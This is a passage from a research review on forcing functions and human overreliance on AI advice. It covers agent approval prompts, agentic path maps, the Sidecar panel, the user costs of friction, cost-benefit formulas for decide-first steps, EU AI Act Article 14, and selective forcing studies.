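This is similar to a decide-first design, but with many small decisions instead of one. With User Echo, people contributed once and could then copy the rest. This design may avoid that problem because the learner has to keep contributing as the solution takes shape. However, the aim was to help novices learn, and an experienced programmer who wants working code may find that reasoning through each step takes longer than writing the code.

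### Why approval prompts can become routine clicks

An agent's mistakes can cost money or be impossible to undo, so many agents ask for permission before taking certain actions. Like a forcing function, an approval prompt stops the work until the person responds, but it requires only a click. Ghosh and colleagues used a "Proceed" button, which also required only a click, as their version without forcing.

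Approval can also fail when the person is paying attention. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher reads the agent's actions, confirms that the price matches the website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. On the day of the trip, the aquarium demands a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

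The agent correctly answered the question the teacher asked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this kind of answer "task-valid" but not "user-valid", meaning that it meets the stated requirements but not the person's actual needs. A more capable agent could make the same mistake, since the teacher hadn't said where the children lived. Another "Buy these tickets?" prompt wouldn't have helped, because the teacher didn't know that the price depended on residency.

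An agent could ask about every such choice, but it might then ask too often. If an agent asks for permission 40 times a day and one request in 200 is for a harmful action, its user sees one harmful request in a five-day week, on average. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, she has to spend 100 minutes a week to catch it. If she approves everything without reading, she makes the right decision 99.5 percent of the time.

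She also learns from experience that she rarely finds a problem when she checks. After several days without a harmful request, she may fall back on the kind of general rule that Buçinca and colleagues described, and the dangerous prompt may look like all the others. Even a conscientious person can come to treat a prompt as routine in this way, as de Jong warned about repeated reflection questions.

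Evidence from 2026 that this happens with agents is mostly indirect. The padded prompts in Chen and Gero's experiment show that some people start looking for the easiest way to satisfy a requirement within an hour. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' assumptions group had to answer a question about only one step of each plan, but on average they answered questions about several. Their session also lasted about an hour, however, and they could earn a bonus for good feedback. Neither experiment shows what people do with the same prompt after a month. To measure that, researchers would have to plant a few harmful requests in the first week and a few more much later, then compare the approval rates.

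Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that interrupting people to clarify every consequential choice is "untenable", because complex tasks involve too many choices and people don't want to watch an agent work. They propose showing people the choices after the agent has finished.

### Showing the paths an agent did not take

An agentic path map displays the choices an agent made, the alternatives it could have chosen and the result of each. The teacher would see one price for state residents and another for visitors, and immediately know which applied. The agent wouldn't have to stop and ask while it looked up the prices. The map has to appear before any action that can't be undone, such as the purchase.

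Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea with 48 people and an agent that analyses data. Analysts make many defensible choices, such as which data points to exclude, and different choices can lead to very different answers. Participants first gave their own answer to a question about data, then saw either one AI analysis with an extreme result or several based on different choices, and then answered again.

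The experimenters measured reliance as the weight of advice, which is usually calculated as

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer).

If someone first estimates an effect at 10 points, sees an analysis that puts it at 30 and settles on 25, she has given the analysis a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the analysis, and a weight of 1 means she fully adopted its answer.

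Participants gave less weight to the extreme result when they saw several analyses, and their final answers were closer to the middle of the range of possible results. When asked what they would try next, they rarely suggested a specific alternative to the AI's choices. This finding may be more important for forcing functions, because it suggests that a prompt to "check the agent's work" won't reveal a hidden choice to somebody who doesn't know there was a choice to make.

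In this experiment, "overreliance" meant treating one possible result as if it were the only one. Most of the research described here uses the word to mean accepting wrong answers, but all of the analyses in this experiment were defensible. Some of the improvement required little thought, because a person who simply averaged the numbers on the screen would end up closer to the middle once there were several.

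Participants did report slightly more of the kind of mental effort that aids understanding. They also found the material harder and the display more taxing. Showing nine paths instead of three added little, so a small selection may be enough. But the software has to choose which alternatives to show, and if it leaves out the visitors' price, the teacher is no better off.

### Using the time while an agent works

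Agents often take a minute or more to finish a step, and people could spend that time thinking about the task. Pu, Cai and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto studied these waits in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026). They interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent for errors or wrong assumptions, but most found its log of actions hard to understand. One person without a technical background had given up trying to evaluate it and said, "I basically trust it."

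Pu and colleagues built a side panel called Sidecar that reads the agent's log while the agent works. It lists decisions the agent has made without instructions, such as its formula for how many dishes a potluck needs. It also suggests ideas the user could explore, and has a chat where the user can ask about the agent's work without interrupting it.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web applications. The agent's typical wait was a little over a minute in both conditions.

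| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of (median, 1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

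All three differences in the ratings were significant. Six participants also found decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working, when they could still correct it. This is a more promising use of waiting time than the plain delays Tan and colleagues tested, because Sidecar gave people specific decisions to think about.

Sidecar isn't a forcing function, however, because people can ignore it. Pu and colleagues designed it that way after interviewees said they didn't want pop-ups. One predicted that they would react to a prominent suggestion with "don't tell me what to do". Participants opened 45 of the 112 decisions and ideas that Sidecar listed and left most of the others alone. A person who trusts the agent too much can therefore skip an important decision.

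The experiment didn't measure whether Sidecar reduces overreliance. The agents had no planted errors, so there is no record of how many bad decisions people missed. The participants were experienced with agents, knew researchers were recording them and used Sidecar for only about 15 minutes. Five of them said its novelty made it more engaging.

Sidecar's suggestions also come from an AI and can be wrong or irrelevant. One designer with no coding background got questions about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent, but she would rather have known why the agent had chosen a particular font. Participants could also turn a suggestion into an instruction for the agent with a click. They moved 28 pieces of text from Sidecar to the agent's message box, some written by Sidecar and some by themselves, and sent half of them without further editing. If people accept Sidecar's instructions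 without reading them closely, they may be relying on one AI to check another.

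## What forcing costs users in time, effort and satisfaction

Unlike Sidecar, a forcing step is hard to ignore, so it burdens even people who don't want it. Researchers often use "friction" for four of its effects: extra time per decision, mental workload, dislike of the interface and lower trust in the AI. These don't always increase together. A radiologist might take three seconds to enter her own category before seeing the AI's and still be irritated every time, while a colleague might spend an extra minute on each image and find the work more satisfying.

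### How to measure the four costs

Even when software logs time precisely, the result depends on how much of the work is timed. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day work week. One group used a chatbot that would draft text from the start. Another group used a chatbot that would discuss the essay but not draft any of it until the person had written a position and a supporting argument. Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages for errors, without AI help.

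People who had to write first spent longer on the essay and reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot, but they checked the passages faster, and total time did not differly significantly. Timing only the essay would have missed the time saved later. That saving probably depended on the passages using the same sources as the essay, so a radiologist whose next image belongs to a different patient can't expect to save time in the same way.

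Cau and Spano point out that studies of AI-assisted decisions rarely measure mental workload. A common instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also choose which scale in each pair contributed more to the workload, and the scales they choose more often count for more in the score. Many researchers skip this step and simply average the six ratings, which gives the "raw" score.

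Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, used five of the scales, each from 1 to 10, and left out physical demand. A high performance rating means the person felt successful, so they subtracted it from 11 before averaging. A radiologist who rated mental demand 7, time pressure 5, performance 8, effort 6 and frustration 4 would score (7 + 5 + 3 + 6 + 4) / 5, or 5.0.

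In one study, 297 workers wrote professional briefs with a chatbot. About half of them first went through planning steps, and this group's workload score was 4.71, compared with 3.96 for the rest. The planning group scored about a point higher on both feeling rushed and frustration. The differences in mental demand and effort were about half as large and could be due to chance. The workload score averages these ratings as if they were all equally bad, but the designer of a forcing step wants people to think harder, so higher mental demand, unlike frustration, may be a sign that the step works.

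Researchers measure dislike by asking people whether they found a system useful or would want to use it again. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used five scales adapted from the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of why people adopt software. Usability ratings for three AI interfaces did not differ significantly, but people who saw a recommended treatment were more likely than the others to report several kinds of influence on their thinking. An interface can therefore change how people use its advice without changing how they rate it.

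Lower trust is a cost only if the AI deserved the trust that people lost. If a radiologist believes her AI is right 99 percent of the time when it is right 85 percent of the time, a forcing step that exposes some of its errors should lower her trust. Her view of the AI would then be more accurate, but her lower score on a questionnaire would look like a drawback. Asan's *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment on breast cancer detection with 28 healthcare professionals. When the AI showed high confidence scores, they trusted it substantially more, but they also overrelied on it and made less accurate diagnoses.

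Researchers could separate deserved from undeserved trust by asking people how often they think the AI is right and comparing their answers with the AI's actual accuracy. Asking about trust during a task doesn't seem to change behaviour much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people followed wrong advice 34.8 percent of the time when they had to report their trust and 37.2 percent when they did not, and their accuracy was similar.

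### Six kinds of support for one decision

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, measured accuracy, engagement, trust and cognitive load. They showed 108 people pairs of meals and asked which would keep blood sugar steadier in somebody with type 2 diabetes. Participants first chose alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and finally saw it again with one of six kinds of support, each given to 18 people. They could then change their answer.

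Two of the six kinds were explanations, given as a short text or as labels on the photographs. The paper calls the other four forcing functions. With these, people saw confidence levels for the AI and themselves, estimated both levels themselves, answered questions about the meals, or looked at a chart of their own and the AI's past performance. Only estimating and answering questions required people to act, so the confidence levels and the chart are closer to extra information than to forcing steps.

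| Support | Effect on accuracy | Ease and usefulness (1 to 7) | Trust and comfort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | Improved | 5.20 | 5.11 |
| Labelled photographs | No significant change | 5.44 | 5.43 |
| Confidence levels shown | Improved | 4.94 | 5.24 |
| Confidence levels entered | No significant change | 4.11 | 4.19 |
| Questions | Conflicting accounts | 5.32 | 5.24 |
| Performance chart | Borderline improvement | 3.85 | 4.04 |

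The clearest result is that entering confidence levels made the AI seem less useful and less trustworthy than a text explanation did, without making people more accurate. The results for questions are much less clear because the paper is inconsistent. The ratings shown here come from its table, but its text attributes the low ratings in the last row to questions. One passage reports that questions often reduced accuracy, and another that they improved it.

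The engagement score appears to reflect how often people changed their answers. For five of the six kinds of support, people changed fewer answers when the support appeared than when they first saw the AI's suggestion. Among those who entered confidence levels, the figure fell from 0.072 to 0.006, so they changed almost nothing, and one of them had already decided by then. All participants had recorded their own answer at the start, so the experiment tested each kind of support as an addition to a decide-first design.

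Chen, Luo and Sra found no significant difference in load, but their measure was unlikely to detect one because it combined a question about how mentally demanding the task was with one about how consistent the AI seemed. They also calculated an "information load" for each kind of support from features such as text length, but this describes what was on the screen rather than how hard users worked. The paper's conclusion that questions hurt performance by adding mental effort therefore has little direct support.

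The paper also reports that trust fell significantly with questions, from 5.06 to 4.28 (p = 0.032), although its table gives this result for the performance chart. The first questionnaire asked about AI tools that people already used, while the second asked about the AI in the experiment, so the fall may only mean that people trusted this AI less than tools such as ChatGPT. The paper describes a fall in the complexity ratings from 5.33 to 4.06 as a reduction in complexity, but a score of 7 meant "very simple", so the fall means that people found the system harder to understand.

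Even the accuracy results need some caution. To estimate a participant's confidence level, the software used the correct answer to the current question, which a real system wouldn't have. The correct answer came from a rule that gave the balance of protein and fat priority over carbohydrate, so a person who thought carefully about blood sugar and chose the meal with less carbohydrate could get the question wrong.

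### Better work, worse ratings

Kewenig and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence that people can dislike what helps them. Before the chatbot wrote a draft, some participants had to plan the brief by specifying its message, reader and purpose, then choosing how to break up the task. An AI judge scored their briefs 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters, who assessed about a fifth of the briefs, put the gain at 0.44 points. The human raters saw the original formatting, which may have influenced them because briefs written with the planning steps had more headings.

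The same participants rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They also seem to have thought they did worse. The sum of the five workload scales rose by 3.7 points with the planning steps, but the four scales that Kewenig and colleagues report separately account for only about 2.9 of those points. The rest must come from the fifth scale, on which participants rated their own performance roughly 0.8 points lower.

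People judge an interface partly by how smoothly the work goes, so a step that makes them stop and decide feels like a failure of the tool. They can't see the worse work they would have produced without that step. They can also misjudge how fast they work. Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The low helpfulness ratings may still have been fair. Participants took 27.8 minutes with the planning steps and 16.4 without, and many people would not spend 11 extra minutes on a gain of 0.09 points. Ratings are a poor measure of the quality of the work, but they help show whether users think the improvement is worth their time. The experiment measured the quality of the briefs and did not test whether people accepted the AI's errors.

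A forcing step doesn't have to feel like a burden, however. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes a tool that asks users questions about an acting role but leaves the writing to them. Users felt less burdened and more motivated. The questions gave them somewhere to start, whereas most forcing steps delay an answer that people could otherwise have immediately.

The table puts these results beside those of earlier experiments.

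| Experiment | Forcing step | Reliance or performance | Cost to users | Trade-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Decide-first, delay, on-request | Less overreliance on one of two measures | More complex; trust and preference not significantly lower | Weak |
| Chen, Luo and Sra | Entering confidence levels | No significant gain in accuracy | Less useful, less trusted | Cost without a clear benefit |
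| Ghosh and colleagues | Questions about a plan's assumptions | Less overreliance than with what-if questions, but not than with no forcing | No significant difference in helpfulness from what-if questions | Not shown |
| Kewenig and colleagues | Planning before a draft | Better briefs | Less helpful, higher workload, more time | Yes, for quality |
| Su and colleagues | Writing before the chatbot drafts | Faster checking afterwards | More effort, similar total time | Partly |
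| Chen and Gero | Six chatbot frictions | Better recall with five of the six | Higher workload, more time, but more ownership | Yes, for recall |
| *Stop Writing for Me* | Questions instead of text | Reliance not reported | Lower burden, more motivation | No cost found |

Only the first three experiments measured how people responded to wrong advice, and none clearly shows that people most dislike the steps that best reduce overreliance. The better evidence for a trade-off concerns writing quality and what people remember of the writing. Forcing often took extra time and effort in these experiments, but it did not always lead to dislike or lower trust.

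### When a forcing step is worth the time

A hospital can weigh the cost of a forcing step against its benefit by estimating three quantities: the seconds it adds to each decision, the errors it prevents per thousand decisions and the cost of an error. The step pays for itself when an average error costs more than

(extra hours per thousand decisions × cost of an hour) / net errors prevented per thousand decisions.

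In this invented example, an AI gives wrong advice on 50 of 1,000 mammograms. Requiring the radiologist to decide before seeing the AI's advice adds 20 seconds to each reading, or 5.6 hours in total, which costs $1,000 at $180 an hour. The radiologist catches 10 more of the AI's errors but rejects 4 more correct recommendations, so the step prevents 6 errors overall. The step saves money if the average error costs more than $167.

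| Version of the step | Extra seconds | AI errors newly caught | Correct advice newly rejected | Net errors prevented | Pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 10 | 4 | 6 | $167 |
| Quicker | 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 | $42 |
| Less effective | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Causes more underreliance | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Never pays |

The step's value depends more on the net number of errors it prevents than on the seconds it takes. A hospital that counted only the 10 errors caught would think the version in the last row paid for itself at $100 per error.

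The step's value also depends on which kinds of error it prevents and causes. If the 10 errors caught were missed cancers and the 4 new ones were unnecessary appointments at $500 each, the step would cost $3,000 in all, including $2,000 for the appointments. It would be worthwhile if a missed cancer costs more than $300, which it certainly does. If the 10 errors caught were unnecessary appointments and the 4 new ones were missed cancers, the step would save $5,000 in appointments, but no sensible hospital would accept four missed cancers in exchange.

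Real experiments give less favourable figures. The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested would add 8.3 hours to 1,000 decisions. If the one-percentage-point gain on the ingredient choice was real at all, the wait would prevent 10 errors, or one for every 50 minutes added. There was no gain for the complete decision, so no amount of added time would have been justified on that measure.

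### Whether people keep using it

The calculation assumes that everyone keeps using the software. Suppose the AI prevents 30 errors per thousand compared with radiologists reading alone, and adding a forcing step raises this to 36. If more than one in six radiologists then stop using the AI, the hospital will have more errors than before it added the step. Even a hospital that cares only about accuracy therefore needs radiologists to be satisfied enough to keep using the software.

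Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that professionals may accept friction in high-stakes work, but consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. This is his opinion, but the same article mentions a review of more than 100 studies which found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. By the same logic, a forcing step that takes nearly as much work as the task gives people a reason to stop using the AI or bypass the step.

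People can find workarounds quickly, as participants in Chen and Gero's experiment did when they padded their prompts. Good habits may also fade once the step is removed. In Kewenig and colleagues' study, where every participant could win a £20 bonus for a top brief, participants wrote a second brief without the planning steps. Of those who had used the steps for the first brief, 37 percent pasted much of the task description straight into the chatbot, compared with 44 percent of the others. The group that had used the steps still wrote slightly better prompts and briefs on average, without reporting a higher workload or taking noticeably longer.

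There is very little long-term or field evidence on these costs. Most of the experiments in the comparison ran in a single session, with people paid to finish it. Kewenig and colleagues contacted participants again after three days, but to test their memory, and only about half replied. Nobody yet knows how many radiologists would still fill in a decide-first form honestly after six months, or whether they would resent it less once they were used to it.

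### Who might require it anyway

Patients bear most of the harm from a radiologist's errors, so her preferences about a forcing step are not the only ones that count. A hospital, an insurer or a regulator might require a step that she finds annoying and would switch off.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already addresses overreliance on AI. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, especially when the system makes recommendations for human decisions.

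Article 14's awareness requirement is much weaker than a requirement for a forcing step. The article doesn't require systems to make users decide first, wait or answer a question, and it sets no limit on how much wrong advice people may accept. A provider might argue that a warning and some training are enough, although a course didn't fully protect the physicians in the trial that Sánchez reviewed. But oversight measures must be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could expect more than a warning where errors are dangerous.

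The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. This rule forces a check before action and takes considerable staff time, but it can't ensure that either person looks carefully.

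None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which would probably include the radiologist's software.

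## Choosing when and for whom to force thinking

If a radiologist with an accurate AI must complete a forcing step on every image, it will mostly interrupt her when she is about to accept good advice. The software could instead require the step only where it is likely to help. To choose those cases, a designer needs some idea of why people accept wrong advice, and researchers disagree about this.

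### Weighing the effort of checking

According to the dual-process account, people accept wrong advice because they think quickly, and interrupting them prompts slower thinking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit, perhaps unconsciously, and rely on the AI when checking isn't worth the effort.

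If a check always reveals the right answer, a person who reasons this way will check when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of a right answer > cost of checking.

In five studies testing the account, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They usually earned $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five and a right answer earns a 1-cent bonus, checking the AI's answer is worth 0.2 cents on average, or 0.6 seconds of pay. With a 50-cent bonus, checking is worth 10 cents, or 30 seconds of pay.

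Each maze had four possible exits, and only one was real. The AI named an exit and, in some versions, explained its answer by showing a path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

| What changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, no explanation | Rose |
| Highlighted path added to the AI's answer | Fell in hard mazes, no clear change in easy or medium ones |
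| Path described in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighted | Rose in medium and hard mazes |
| Highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall | Fell to zero |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Fell |

The blue path's perfect score comes from only 15 people, in a study without advance predictions, but the general pattern fits the account well. The highlighted path helped in the hard mazes, where it saved people the most work, while written directions were no better than no explanation. In the fifth study, people could give up some of their pay for an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for written directions.

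The cost-benefit account predicts that overreliance can fall without interrupting people, if checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable. The dual-process account doesn't predict this, though its defenders could reply that a bonus motivates people to think slowly. Shaw and Nave's finding that people rejected more faulty advice when they got money and feedback is also compatible with both accounts. The maze studies show that effort and reward affect overreliance, but they don't show that people calculate costs and benefits.

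The two accounts differ more in what they imply for design. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by reducing the effort people save when they rely on the AI. A radiologist who has to enter her own category first saves less effort by accepting the AI's. But if she can enter any category in a second, accepting the AI's still takes almost no effort, and the step should do little to reduce her reliance. A designer who accepts this account would first look for ways to make errors easier to see, and add a forcing step only where that fails.

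Such ways may be hard to find in tasks other than mazes. In these studies, the explanation for every wrong answer visibly crossed a wall, but when an AI misreads a shadow on a mammogram, nothing in its output marks the error.

### What a plain interruption can tell researchers

In a 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Jessica Hullman says she is somewhat disappointed when she reads that a forcing function improved people's decisions, because the solution seems to be simply to interrupt them. If that is enough, she argues, then researchers were wrong to assume that people were deciding deliberately. It is harder to improve the decisions of people who think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs.

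In a follow-up comment, she suggests treating the effect of a plain interruption as a baseline rather than dismissing such results. This effect estimates how much paying attention achieves on its own. Suppose a new explanation that appears after a pause reduces a radiologist's errors by 10 points. If the pause alone reduces them by 8, the explanation has added only 2, but without the baseline its designer would credit it with all 10.

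Many forcing steps combine an interruption with new information, which makes it hard to tell which one reduces overreliance. The highlighted paths in the hard mazes don't have this problem, because they reduced overreliance without an interruption. Hullman also warns that focusing on one small nudge can hide differences in why people don't think and how they react to being interrupted. Both affect the choice of whom to interrupt.

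### Working out when to step in

Selective forcing means showing the step only when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. For each image, the software has to estimate:

- q, the chance that the AI is wrong about this image;
- G, how much the step would raise this radiologist's accuracy if the AI is wrong, and L, how much it would lower her accuracy if the AI is right;
- c, the cost of the time the step takes, and V, the cost of an error.

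It then shows the step only if

q × G − (1 − q) × L > c / V.

The break-even condition for a forcing step can include the cost of time and be applied to each image separately. In an invented example, the step raises a radiologist's accuracy by 30 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 3 when the AI is right. The step takes 20 seconds of the radiologist's time, which costs $1, and an average error costs $500. The step is then worthwhile on any image where the AI has more than a 9.7 percent chance of being wrong.

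Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and the software can sort them by risk.

| Chance that the AI is wrong | Images | AI errors | Newly caught | Right advice newly rejected | Net errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 4.8 | 23.5 | −18.7 |
| 12% | 150 | 18 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 32% | 50 | 16 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

A forcing step on every image would add about 13.5 errors and cost $1,000 in time. Using it on only the 200 riskier images would prevent about 5 errors and cost $200.

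The right threshold also depends on the person. If a forcing step raises a resident's accuracy by 10 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 10 points when the AI is right, the step is worthwhile only when the AI has more than a 51 percent chance of being wrong. If the hospital cares only about today's accuracy, her software should almost never show the step.

### Estimating who is more likely to be right

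Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023, *Who Should I Trust*) built a system that estimates how likely the AI and the user are each to be right. Participants saw five facts about somebody, such as age, occupation and working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The software estimated each participant's accuracy from their earlier judgments rather than their stated confidence, because a small preliminary study had found no relation between people's confidence and their accuracy. Each participant first judged 20 profiles alone. The software turned these answers into if-then rules that seemed to describe how the participant decided, and the participant could correct them. For each new profile, the software found the ten most similar profiles with known incomes and used the rules to predict how the participant would have judged them. It estimated from this how likely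 the participant was to be right about the new profile, then compared that estimate with the AI's confidence.

When the software estimated that a participant was more likely to be right than the AI, one version required the participant to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise, it showed the answer at once, deliberately using anchoring to pull people towards the AI. Another version hid the AI's recommendation when the person was more likely to be right and showed only the explanation. A third always showed the recommendation, along with estimates of how likely the person and the AI were to be right. The analysis covered 289 people, who each judged 20 further profiles. The AI was right on 70 percent of these.

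| Version | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's recommendation and confidence | 72.0% |
| Recommendation with both estimates | 75.8% |
| Selective decide-first | 76.7% |
| Selectively hidden recommendation | 75.4% |

All three new versions did better than either the AI or people alone, but only selective decide-first was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027, against 0.078 for the other two). It led to about one more correct decision in 20. In both selective versions, people agreed with wrong advice significantly less often, without a significant drop in how often they agreed with right advice.

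However, nobody in the experiment had to decide first on every profile, so the results can't show whether choosing the cases worked better than an ordinary decide-first design.

Ma and colleagues' estimates were also only moderately good. In an earlier test on profiles that either the person or the AI got right, but not both, their method correctly identified which one was right 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for a rule based only on the AI's confidence. The method needs 20 unaided decisions from each user and a task that simple rules can describe. Radiologists could supply enough past readings, but the method wouldn't suit mammograms because they can't be reduced to five facts.

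Participants found selective decide-first more complex than seeing the AI's confidence, but not significantly more demanding. About half said having to answer first made them think more about the task. Most of the rest said it had little influence, because they treated the AI as a second opinion anyway.

### Learning which kind of help to give

A system can also choose among several kinds of help. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes software that used records of earlier users to learn which kind to offer. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions bring the most reward in each situation. "Offline" means it learns from stored data, so users aren't exposed to its early mistakes.

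Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wants to become more flexible. The researchers collected data from 142 people, who answered questions with no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation only on request. The software then learned one policy to improve the accuracy of decisions and another to improve learning, measured by later questions without help. The inputs were the participant's Need for Cognition and knowledge, the kind of question, and whether the AI was right.

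In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy led to significantly better decisions than always showing a recommendation and explanation. In the first, people with a high Need for Cognition reached 75 percent accuracy under this policy, compared with 71.4 percent for the AI alone and 59 percent for people alone. In the second, the policy also beat both always showing only an explanation and choosing the type of help at random.

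These gains depend on information that no real system would have. The software read from the answer key whether the AI was right, a simplification that the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The accuracy policy mostly gave no help when the AI was wrong and a full recommendation when it was right. Since there were only two options, the software could have recommended the other one whenever the AI was wrong.

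Even with the answer key, high scorers were right only about 75 percent of the time. They would have reached about 88 percent if they had accepted every right recommendation and been right on 59 percent of the remaining questions. They fell 13 points short either because the software didn't always show them the right recommendation or because they didn't always follow it.

The learning policy was less successful and never significantly beat the ordinary recommendation and explanation in the first experiment. In that experiment, it taught people with a low Need for Cognition more than the accuracy policy did, but this result did not recur in the larger experiment. The researchers suspect that none of the four kinds of help is reliably good at teaching.

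In the first experiment, when the AI was wrong, people made more mistakes if they saw only its explanation than if they also saw its recommendation. The explanation in these cases gave a true but unhelpful fact in favour of the worse exercises, for example that running is intense when the person wanted flexibility. People may have thought hard about that fact and reached the wrong answer on their own. So, contrary to a common assumption, a system that chooses the help requiring the most thought will not always choose the help that best protects people from errors.

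### When time is short

Time pressure can change which design is best. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compares showing the AI's advice immediately, showing it after people have decided, and mixing the two. Under time pressure, showing advice immediately became significantly faster than either alternative. Overreliance rose marginally in the decide-first design, though the researchers caution that this probably depends on how much pressure people feel at each stage.

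A decide-first step might therefore take relatively more time in an emergency department than on a quiet afternoon, and protect doctors less. Selective software that used the same estimates of G, L and c in both situations would show the step too often in the emergency department.

### Friction that spreads to other questions

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tried selective forcing with a language model. They had 100 people answer multiple-choice questions on four subjects, and everyone could click a button to see the model's answer. In the friction group, people who had done better than the model in a subject had to click a second button to see it. A message above that button gave the model's average score and their own estimated score in that subject, and asked whether they really wanted to see the model's answer.

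| Subject | Model's accuracy | Saw the friction (of 53) | People's accuracy: no friction → friction group | People's guess of the model's accuracy: no friction → friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% → 46% | 53% → 45% |
| Mathematics | about 30% | 49 | 67% → 66% | 63% → 57% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% → 58% | 58% → 53% |
| Biology | about 90% | 0 | 67% → 67% | 60% → 55% |

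The friction group asked for the model's answer significantly less often in every subject, without a significant change in accuracy. Collins and colleagues call this a reduction in overreliance, but they counted how often participants clicked to see the model's answer, not how often they accepted wrong answers. Some participants said they clicked only out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had.

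Surprisingly, people also clicked less in biology, where none of them saw the friction. They may have concluded from the messages in other subjects that the model was poor in general, or they may have become more confident in themselves. The guesses in the table point in this direction, but their standard errors of 6 to 8 points are too large to settle it. The model was far better than the participants in biology, so the friction discouraged people from asking for help where they most needed it. Accuracy didn't suffer, but both groups scored 67 percent when they could have scored about 90 by always asking for the model's answer and accepting it.

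The software's estimate of each person's ability was also rough because it came from only five quiz questions per subject. Someone who guesses among four options has a 37 percent chance of getting at least two of the five right. Two correct answers were enough for the software to tell someone they were better than the model at mathematics. Wrongly telling people this could do real harm if the model were more accurate.

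Hullman's baseline would help here too. The friction combined an extra click with information about the model's accuracy, and no group got the click alone. People also asked for less help in biology, which suggests that the information mattered, since an extra click in one subject gives them no obvious reason to ask for less help in another.

A simpler way to be selective is to let users choose. In the third experiment by Lu and colleagues, 336 people judged film reviews with an AI's help, and some could request a second opinion on its recommendation. Overall, this option reduced overreliance but raised underreliance, much as always showing a second opinion had. Among people who made at least one request, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. These people chose to ask, so the better result may partly reflect who they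 were, although the researchers compared them with similar people who had no such option.

### Who gains from being made to think

To build a system that adapts to its users, designers need to know which differences between people matter. The trait researchers have examined most often in these experiments is Need for Cognition, and the results conflict.

| Experiment | Help or forcing step | Who gained more |
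|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Decide-first, delay, on-request | High scorers, but possibly by chance |
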